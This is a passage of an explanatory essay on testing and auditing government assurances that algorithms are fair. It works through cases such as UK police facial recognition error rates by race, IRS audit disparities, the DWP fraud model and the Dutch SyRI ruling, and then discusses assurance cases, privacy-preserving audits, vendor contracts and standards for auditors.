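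| Threshold (standard deviations above group A's average) | False matches, group A | False matches, group B | Ratio | Expected in 1,000 searches of each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 | 23 and 67 |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.62% | 4.6 | 1 and 6 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.023% | 7.3 | 0.03 and 0.23 |

A higher threshold is better for everyone here, since the gap between the groups falls from over 4 percentage points to 0.02. But the software is no less biased, and the ratio between the groups has grown. At the highest threshold, a test with 1,000 searches per group would usually record no false matches, and the police could truthfully say they found no significant difference.

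A better claim would replace the word "bias" with a limit on the false match rate, for example fewer than one false match per 1,000 searches in every group. The police would also have to state the threshold and commit to staying at or above it, because an officer can invalidate the claim by lowering it.

### The Police National Database

The clearest example of this problem became public in December 2025. British police also use facial recognition after the event, comparing a picture of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The Home Office, which provides the system, commissioned NPL to test the system's algorithm, made by Cognitec, and published the findings in its *Summary* (2025).

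NPL measured the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people not in the database that still return a match. At a lower threshold, the rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to Quinn in *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias*. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

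Even these results would pass the four-fifths rule if the police compared the shares of searches that returned no false match, which were 94.5% for Black people and 99.96% for white people, a ratio of 0.95. Yet a Black person was well over 100 times as likely as a white person to get a false match.

The Home Office admitted that on some settings the system was more likely to misidentify Black and Asian people (The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025)) and said it "had acted on the findings". But the policing minister, Sarah Jones, told Parliament in January 2026 that the Home Office had received NPL's initial findings in March 2024 (Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2026)), about 20 months before it published anything.

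Police chiefs had responded in the meantime by raising the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. They reversed the decision a month later, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. At the higher threshold, the proportion of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. That drop matters if many of the lost matches were correct, but the figure counts all possible matches, including wrong faces. The police also needed to know how often the extra matches at the lower threshold included the right person.

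Jones explained that the Home Office had ordered the test so that forces could "assure themselves" that they were meeting the equality duty (Parallel Parliament's *Police* (2025)). The Bridges judgment may therefore have helped prompt the test, but it did not stop the police from returning to the setting that caused the bias after they had learned of it.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police but heard of the problem only in the week before publication. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

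The Home Office mainly replied that it had tested and bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. It also asked the police inspectorate to look at how forces use the technology. A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) explains that NPL had tested an algorithm from Idemia for a new national matching service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reported that, over a range of thresholds, the algorithm found every person it should have and returned no false matches for any group.

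This result is much better than Cognitec's, but it still needs a sample size. As a rule of thumb, zero errors in *n* trials are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3/*n*. Zero false matches would be compatible with a rate of up to about 1% in 300 searches, but only about 0.01% in 30,000. The result also covers only one algorithm at certain thresholds. It doesn't apply to searches with Cognitec's software or to live cameras, which used an algorithm from a third company, NEC.

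### Race-blind tax audits in the US

The IRS, the US tax authority, said that it chose tax returns for audit by a race-blind method and did not even collect information on race, according to *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits* (Schofield, 2023). The lack of data on race made the race-blind claim look convincing, but it also left the IRS unable to see whether its audits fell more heavily on one race.

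Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) got around this problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. Their team included researchers at Stanford and economists from the Treasury, the IRS's parent department. That partnership gave them 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mostly from 2014 (Star Tribune, *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds*), which outsiders could not have assembled from public records.

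Researchers estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from names and addresses. Because those estimates are often wrong, they calculated the gap in two ways, one likely to understate it and the other likely to overstate it.

Suppose a hypothetical town has two groups of taxpayers of equal size. Everyone in the first group has an estimated 80% chance of being Black, and everyone in the second has an estimated 20% chance. The IRS audits 1.2% of the first group and 0.6% of the second.

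The first calculation counts each person in the first set as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of a non-Black one, and the reverse in the second:

Black audit rate = 0.8 × 1.2% + 0.2 × 0.6% = 1.08%
Non-Black audit rate = 0.2 × 1.2% + 0.8 × 0.6% = 0.72%

The estimated gap is 0.36 percentage points. This understates the real gap if the IRS audits Black people more than their non-Black neighbours, because the calculation spreads those audits over both races.

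The second calculation assumes that race accounts for the whole difference between the two sets. The chance of being Black is 60 points higher in the first set and the audit rate is 0.6 points higher, so going from a 0% to a 100% chance of being Black would raise the audit rate by 1.0 point. This overestimates the gap if people of every race in the first set face more audits, perhaps because they have lower incomes. If both conditions hold, the true gap is between 0.36 and 1.0 points. Elzayn and colleagues used voter records from North Carolina, where voters state their race, to check that the conditions were plausible.

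Applied to the real data, the same approach showed that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The 2023 working paper put the gap at 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points (Procedurally Taxing's *Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*). Together, these figures imply that the IRS audited about 1.2% of Black taxpayers and 0.4% of others at the low end, or 1.6% and 0.3% at the high end.

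Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for low-paid workers. Elzayn and colleagues tested whether errors on tax returns explained the gap, using a set of random IRS audits to simulate other ways of choosing returns. They found that the gap came largely from what the IRS had decided to look for. If it had tried to find as much unpaid tax as possible, Black taxpayers would not have faced higher audit rates. The gap appeared when returns were selected in the simulation to avoid audits that found nothing, or to find wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax.

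Daniel Werfel, then IRS commissioner, told senators in May 2023 that the agency's own early research supported the study's finding. That September he announced that the IRS would substantially reduce audits focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and some similar credits, and change how it selected them. Somebody would have to repeat the study on later returns to find out whether the changes worked. The IRS may struggle to do this alone because it is short of skilled AI staff.

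Elzayn and colleagues refuted the conclusion most people would draw from the IRS's claim, that Black and non-Black taxpayers were about equally likely to face an audit. They did not refute the claim itself, and they themselves describe the selection as race-blind. The UK watchdog was reassured by the same kind of claim, that nationality is "not a risk factor" in the advances model (IMA).

### The reply that a human decides

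DWP, Amsterdam and the Home Office have all said that an employee checks the software's output. After the 2024 analysis came out, a DWP spokesperson said, "Our AI tool does not replace human judgement." The argument is that a biased flag does little harm if people catch the software's mistakes.

DWP has the best case that its model does not decide claims. Its reviewers don't know which requests the model has flagged, so they can hardly defer to it. Foxglove, which had forced the department to explain the system, wrote that it could not show that the model decided anyone's claim (*We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*). Foxglove presumably wanted to find the opposite, so its admission is some evidence for DWP's position.

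But review can't undo the burden of being checked. A claimant whom the model wrongly flags typically waits an extra day for money they may need for food, and an audit takes a taxpayer's time and energy even if it finds they owe nothing. If one group is checked more often for no good reason, it bears more of that burden even if reviewers make no mistakes.

Imperfect reviewers don't remove the disparity either. In 10,000 searches of each group, the police database would wrongly match 4 white people and 550 Black people. If officers catch 95% of the wrong matches in both groups, an average of 0.2 and 27.5 remain. Far fewer people are harmed, but the ratio between the groups stays the same. To make the numbers equal, officers would have to catch 99.96% of the wrong matches of Black people while catching 95% of those of white people.

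This defence is also weak for facial recognition, because the officer is comparing two faces that the software has picked out for being alike. The judges in Bridges did not think the force's human check was enough to discharge the equality duty, noting that people also make mistakes, particularly about identity.

DWP counts every request its reviewers decline as detected fraud. It could test the reviewers by having a second team re-examine a random sample of those requests. Reviewers confirm referrals of UK and non-UK nationals about equally often, but this is reassuring only if they are equally accurate for both groups. If the second team would have paid 3% of the declined UK nationals and 12% of the declined non-UK nationals, the reviewers would be adding to the disparity.

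### How far four cases can take anyone

A re-test can refute a claim only if the claim rules out some result. Amsterdam could conclude that its model had failed because the city had defined failure in advance. A finding of significant disparities on every characteristic tested did not refute the claim of "no immediate concerns", and much worse results probably would not have refuted it either.

A test can also support a claim. NPL's results are fairly good evidence that NEC's software rarely misidentified anyone at a threshold of 0.6 in 2023, but they aren't evidence about a later version, a much longer watchlist or a camera in worse light.

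These cases can't show how often government assurances are wrong, because nobody chose them at random. Journalists and campaigners look where they already suspect a problem, and a finding that a model is fair is less newsworthy. Suppose a government has 200 systems, of which 20 are seriously biased. If outsiders test 5 of the biased systems and 4 of the sound ones, more than half of their tests will find serious bias, although only a tenth of the systems have it.

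Selection can also work in the other direction. All four cases depended on someone in government being willing, or legally obliged, to hand over data, and the agencies with the worst systems may be the best at refusing. If outsiders tested only 1 of the 20 biased systems and 19 of the sound ones, they would find serious bias in 5% of cases and underestimate how common it is. Nobody can tell from the published cases alone which distortion is larger.

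An audit office with access to agencies' files could estimate how often assurance claims are false by drawing claims at random from a public inventory and re-testing each one. If 12 of 60 claims turned out to be false, the estimate would be about 20%, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 32%. That is imprecise, but much better than anything available now. The auditors would need a separate category for claims too vague for any data to contradict, and judging by the US inventories, that category could well be the largest.

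## Who needs to see the evidence, and how much of it

An audit office can re-test an agency's claims only if it can see the agency's data. A claimant whose payment has stopped needs much less evidence, and a judge needs an amount in between. Anex-Ries (2025) points out in *Best Practices for Public Sector AI Use Case Inventories* that detail useful to researchers and legislators may overwhelm ordinary taxpayers, and recommends short summaries alongside the full record. Evidence about bias divides fairly naturally into three levels.

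| Level | Who sees it | What it contains | A fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | Measure, margin, sample and result | The agency measured a gap of 2.3 points and still claimed to be below 2 |
| Technical file | Auditors, regulators and courts | Test plan, analysis code, results for each case without names, the model's inputs | An analyst dropped 300 claims after seeing the results |
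| Direct access | Independent testers | The model and the original claims | Officers were harsher on group B when they decided which claims were fraudulent |

A tester has to reread some of the claims to find the last fault. The agency's arithmetic is correct, so checking it won't reveal the fault.

For the invented fraud model, the public summary could fit on one page.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
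| What does the system do? | It scores new housing claims for fraud. A score above 70 suspends payment for up to three days while an investigator checks the claim. |
| What did we promise? | In December 2025 we promised that the model would wrongly flag no more than 8% of honest claimants in group A or group B, and that the gap between the groups would be below 2 percentage points. |
| What did we find? | In July 2026 we found that version 3.2 had wrongly flagged 400 of 8,000 honest people in group A (5.0%) and 130 of 2,000 in group B (6.5%). The gap was 1.5 points, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.7. |
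| Did the model pass? | We don't know yet. Both rates were below 8%, but we can't say whether the gap is below 2 points. |
| What did we not test? | Renewals, other groups, and whether the model misses more fraud in one group than the other. |
| Who did the test? | Our own officers and analysts, with full access to the model. Nobody outside the agency has repeated it. |
| What happens next? | We are changing the model to narrow the gap and will test the new version before using it. If any test finds a gap of 2 points or more, or a rate above 8%, we will stop suspending payments within 30 days. |
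| How can you check or complain? | Download the counts and the test plan, ask our audit office about the technical file, or ask for a review of your own claim. |

Most of the answers come from the claim the agency has already written. The rows on what it didn't test and who did the testing are new, and they stop readers from assuming too much. An agency that buys its model could add the contract's performance testing requirements, which Anex-Ries also wants agencies to publish.

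Even simple counts can be strong evidence. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) describes how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights investigated the Dutch tax authority's fraud detection for childcare benefits in 2021. The Institute had only tables of the algorithm's past decisions and could not query the model, but its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

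### What the judges couldn't check in SyRI

SyRI was a Dutch government system that linked files from several public bodies and flagged people for possible benefit, tax or labour fraud. The law let it use 17 categories of data. Civil rights groups sued, and The Hague District Court ruled in February 2020 (*ECLI NL RBDHA 2020 1878*).

The claimants described SyRI as a dragnet that used deep learning, while the State described it as a "simple decision tree" that compared existing records. The State would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, because citizens could then adjust their behaviour. The judges concluded that they could not assess whether the State's description was correct.

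The judges could not check the safeguards either. The State said that an inspectorate had validated the models and that staff checked for false positives, but the judges could see neither the validation nor how staff made the final selection. The government had used SyRI only in "problem districts", and the judges saw a risk that it would make links based on bias, for example against people with a lower income or an immigrant background. They could not tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk.

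The Hague District Court held that the SyRI legislation breached the right to private life. It did not find that SyRI discriminated, and it accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify some interference with privacy. The State lost largely because nobody could verify its assurances. The judges also objected that no independent body checked beforehand whether each project needed so much data. The government did not appeal, according to ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comite voor Mensenrechten et al. v. Netherlands*.

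The judgment leaves some room for secrecy. The judges said SyRI needed either insight into the model or other legal safeguards to make up for the lack of it, and they refused to order the State to give the claimants the models. Independent reviewers with access to a confidential technical file might therefore have been enough. The group that advised on SyRI projects could not do that job, because its advice was not binding and its members represented bodies with an interest in catching fraud.

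### Assurance cases and the doubts they list

A technical file can run to hundreds of pages, and a judge or auditor needs to know how those pages support the claim. Safety engineers show this with an assurance case, which *Fair by design* (2024) defines as a structured argument, with evidence, for a particular claim about a particular system. That paper applies the method to claims that an AI system is fair. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) applies it to a simulated copy of UK airspace. It starts from a main claim and adds the context, the evidence and the reasons for choices such as which measure to use.

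Newer versions of the method also list "defeaters", which are doubts that could defeat the claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) explains that defeaters can target the evidence and the argument as well as the claim.

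A short case for the invented model might read:

The claim is that version 3.2 wrongly flags honest new housing claimants in groups A and B at rates less than 2 percentage points apart. The argument is that if officers review a random sample of claims correctly, the error rates in the sample are a fair guide to the rates among all claimants. The evidence is the log of how the agency drew the sample, the officers' decisions, and the counts for each group.

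| Doubt | Kind | Reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charity says the model flagged 9 of the 60 honest group B claimants it helped (15%) | Rebutting | People go to the charity because their payments have stopped, so its clients are not typical | Answered |
| Officers may have been harsher on group B | Undercutting | A second team rechecked 400 fraud findings from each group and disagreed with about 3% in both | Answered |
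| The sample is too small, because the gap could be as large as 2.7 points | Undercutting | None yet | Open |

The agency can't yet assert the claim because one serious doubt is still open. The table improves on an ordinary report because a reader can see which doubt matters and a critic can add a fourth row.

The main criticism is that people who write these cases want to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that those preparing the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

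*Assurance 2.0* (2020) accepts that confirmation bias is a natural concern and notes that outside reviewers usually arrive late. It recommends recording the search for doubts from the start, and sometimes writing a "counter-case", a full argument that the main claim is false. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that listing doubts can become superficial without a systematic process, and that unwritten assumptions can give false confidence.

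There is little controlled evidence on whether assurance cases improve scrutiny. The Nimrod disaster shows that a case can fail badly, but not how often cases prevent disasters. Assurance cases seem worth using to organise a technical file, provided that some of the doubts are written by someone who would be happy to see the claim fail. An assurance case would be a poor substitute for the counts, since a fluent argument may persuade readers who never look at the numbers.

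### "Fraudsters will game it"

The Dutch State's reason for secrecy was partly right. If the invented agency announced that a newly opened bank account adds 20 points to a claim's score, fraudsters would use old accounts. That is a reason to hide the model's inputs and weights, but it doesn't apply to error rates, because knowing that the model wrongly flags 6.5% of honest people in group B doesn't help anyone avoid a flag. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions withheld its referral ratios for fear of gaming, then published them and kept using the model.

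It is harder to decide whether to publish results that people could exploit. If a test showed that the model misses 70% of fraud among renewals, publishing the figure might encourage more people to submit fraudulent renewals. An agency could reasonably keep that number in the technical file, as long as an auditor sees it. Zaccour and colleagues note that the financial sector faces similar risks from transparency and still has standardised audits.

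### "Personal data will leak"

Privacy is a good reason not to publish individual claims, but some ways of protecting it ruin the audit. Zaccour and colleagues tested several of them by training models on data about 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia and 221,702 low-income New York residents, then simulating auditors who received the data in various forms.

Tables of counts generally worked well, even with added noise. Differential privacy adds a random amount to each count, which makes it hard to infer whether any one person is in the data. A setting called ε (epsilon) controls the amount of noise. In the version that Zaccour and colleagues used, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, so with ε = 0.5 each count typically changes by about 3 people. The invented agency might publish 133 wrong flags in group B instead of 130. That would typically change the group's error rate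 by about 0.14 points, which is small compared with the gap's existing sampling uncertainty of 0.60 points. With ε = 0.05, the noise would be ten times as large, at 1.4 points, and would obscure the gap. The agency should therefore publish the ε it used.

Synthetic data, which consists of made-up records that imitate the statistics of real ones, did much worse. All four generators the researchers tried understated the disparities, and one of them, PrivBayes, produced data that suggested parity even when the researchers had built in a large gap. An agency could therefore unintentionally hide its own bias by giving an auditor synthetic data.

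Small extracts can mislead too. When the true gap was 7 points, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 people made the wrong group appear disadvantaged by the model, as did 25% of samples of 500. Removing one important field before auditors ran the data through the model could also conceal a disparity.

For detailed work, it is better to have the auditor examine the data where it is held. The UK government mentions a pilot by its AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined of "secure enclaves", protected environments in which evaluators can work with a system.

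### "The vendor's secrets are protected"

A vendor may have a legitimate secret in how its model works, but disclosing how many honest claimants the model flags reveals very little about that. The contract can still block disclosure. Under M-25-21, for example, US agencies don't have to share their AI code if a contractual obligation prevents it. An agency therefore has to negotiate access before it signs.

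The main US rules on this are in M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). They apply to contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025 and to contracts renewed since then. Contracts must let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter. For independent evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined, which the vendor should not be able to see. The vendor must give the agency enough access and time to do these evaluations. If the agency lets the vendor run the test, it must oversee the test closely and, if practicable, require results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce.

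These terms would have helped South Wales Police, whose supplier would not disclose details of its training data. But OMB only forbids contracts that stop an agency from disclosing the vendor's tests *internally*, so a vendor could accept all of these terms and still bar the agency from telling claimants what the tests found. One more sentence would fix this: "The agency may publish the counts for each group from any test of this system." The required testing terms also don't mention comparing groups. OMB ordered an online collection of resources such as standard contract clauses, but only executive branch agencies can use it, so a city or a campaign group can't copy the best clauses.

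M-25-21 requires agencies that can't access the code, model or data to use another method, such as querying the vendor's service and observing the answers, or sending the vendor test data and getting results back. Sending test data is risky because the vendor could tune its next version to do well on the same cases. It is also hard to reconcile with the advice in M-25-22 to keep test data away from vendors.

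The invented agency could reduce the risk by sending the claims without the officers' decisions or the claimants' groups. The vendor would return only scores, and the agency would calculate the error rates. The vendor might still take special care with a batch it recognised as a test, so the agency should mix the test claims with ordinary ones.

### "We don't have the staff"

Small agencies have the most convincing objection. Filling in the one-page summary might take an afternoon, but the test behind it takes far longer. If an officer needs half an hour to review a claim, 10,000 reviews take 5,000 hours, or about three people working for a year. A small county may not receive that many claims.

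Several counties that use the same model could share the cost of a test. Each should still publish its own counts, because New York's hiring audits showed that a pooled result can hide a bad local one. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that public bodies need guidance on choosing checks, the ability to perform them, and clear responsibility for justifying their reliance on the results. A central team could provide the guidance, design the test and do the statistics, but the agency that stops people's payments should keep that responsibility.

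An agency that can't afford any of this can still write "we have not tested this model for disparities", which is far more useful to a claimant than a vague assurance.

### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only query a system and see its outputs. White-box access lets them inspect its inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers material such as documentation, data and internal test results. The paper concludes that black-box access allows much less scrutiny than the other two. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more positive about black-box access, because auditors can choose their own inputs and get concrete evidence about the real system. But it presents this access as the minimum, so the two papers are compatible.

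An auditor with black-box access to the invented model could submit the same claim under two surnames and see whether the score changed. To calculate a false positive rate, the auditor would also need to know which past claims were honest. Seeing the model's inputs and weights as well would help the auditor find out why group B's rate is higher.

Auditors without any access to a model sometimes rebuild it. The French campaign group La Quadrature du Net did this in 2023 with the family benefits agency's fraud model. Zaccour and colleagues found that audits of rebuilt models can be reliable, but in their parole example the auditors needed about 160% more data. If auditors have the wrong information about the original model, their findings are likely to mislead. Casper and colleagues want audits to state what access the auditors had, which would let readers tell whether an audit tested the original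 model or a rebuilt one.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor with full access may still be lenient with a client who can hire someone else next year. Many organisations don't use an outside auditor at all. Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026) reports the institute's warning that many approaches still rely on self-assessment and voluntary disclosure, with limited evidence that current assurance methods work.

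The best evidence on how auditors should be paid comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

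Measuring smoke is simpler than auditing a fraud model. The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment alone. Still, governments could copy the arrangement quite easily. Agencies could pay into a fund, and an audit office could choose the auditors and repeat a few of their tests. This would also prevent clients from paying for an audit and then declining to publish it, as some of New York's hiring auditors described.

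### Standards for auditors in 2026

An agency that wants to hire an auditor may struggle to tell a good one from a bad one. In its September 2025 roadmap, the UK government said that the quality of services in the country's £1 billion AI assurance market was unclear. It considered certifying professionals, certifying audit methods and accrediting firms, but judged the market too immature to benefit fully from the last two. Certifying AI products was outside the roadmap's scope.

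The government started with the assurance profession instead. In June 2026 it launched a consortium, initially for one year, to write a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills auditors need and map the information they should be able to see. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists the members, which include the UK's accreditation and standards bodies. Three months later, techUK's *One year on* said that all three tasks were still under way and that the sector had no professional body to uphold standards.

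Accreditation has moved faster for a narrower purpose, certifying how organisations manage AI. Companies that certify others against the international standard for this, ISO/IEC 42001, can themselves seek accreditation. UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, gave the first such accreditation to the standards company BSI, and its first group of applicants included six other certifiers. BSI (2026) announced in March that it also had American and Dutch accreditation. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) outlines a companion standard for certifiers, covering, for example, how long an audit should take and when to withdraw a certificate. Individuals can now qualify as lead auditors through a UKAS-accredited scheme run by PECB.

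All of this concerns whether an organisation manages its AI properly, so "we are certified to ISO/IEC 42001" is a process claim. It is a fairly good one, because an outsider has checked it and can withdraw the certificate. But the invented agency could hold a certificate while its model wrongly flagged group B at twice the rate of group A.

A certificate for test results would need agreed ways of measuring them. techUK says that without common benchmarks and metrics, assurance claims are hard to verify or compare between providers. The National Physical Laboratory, which tested the police's facial recognition software, now leads a Centre for AI Measurement that is meant to fill this gap. In the meantime, an agency that advertises a certificate of good management should publish its one-page summary alongside, because the certificate doesn't include an error rate for either group.
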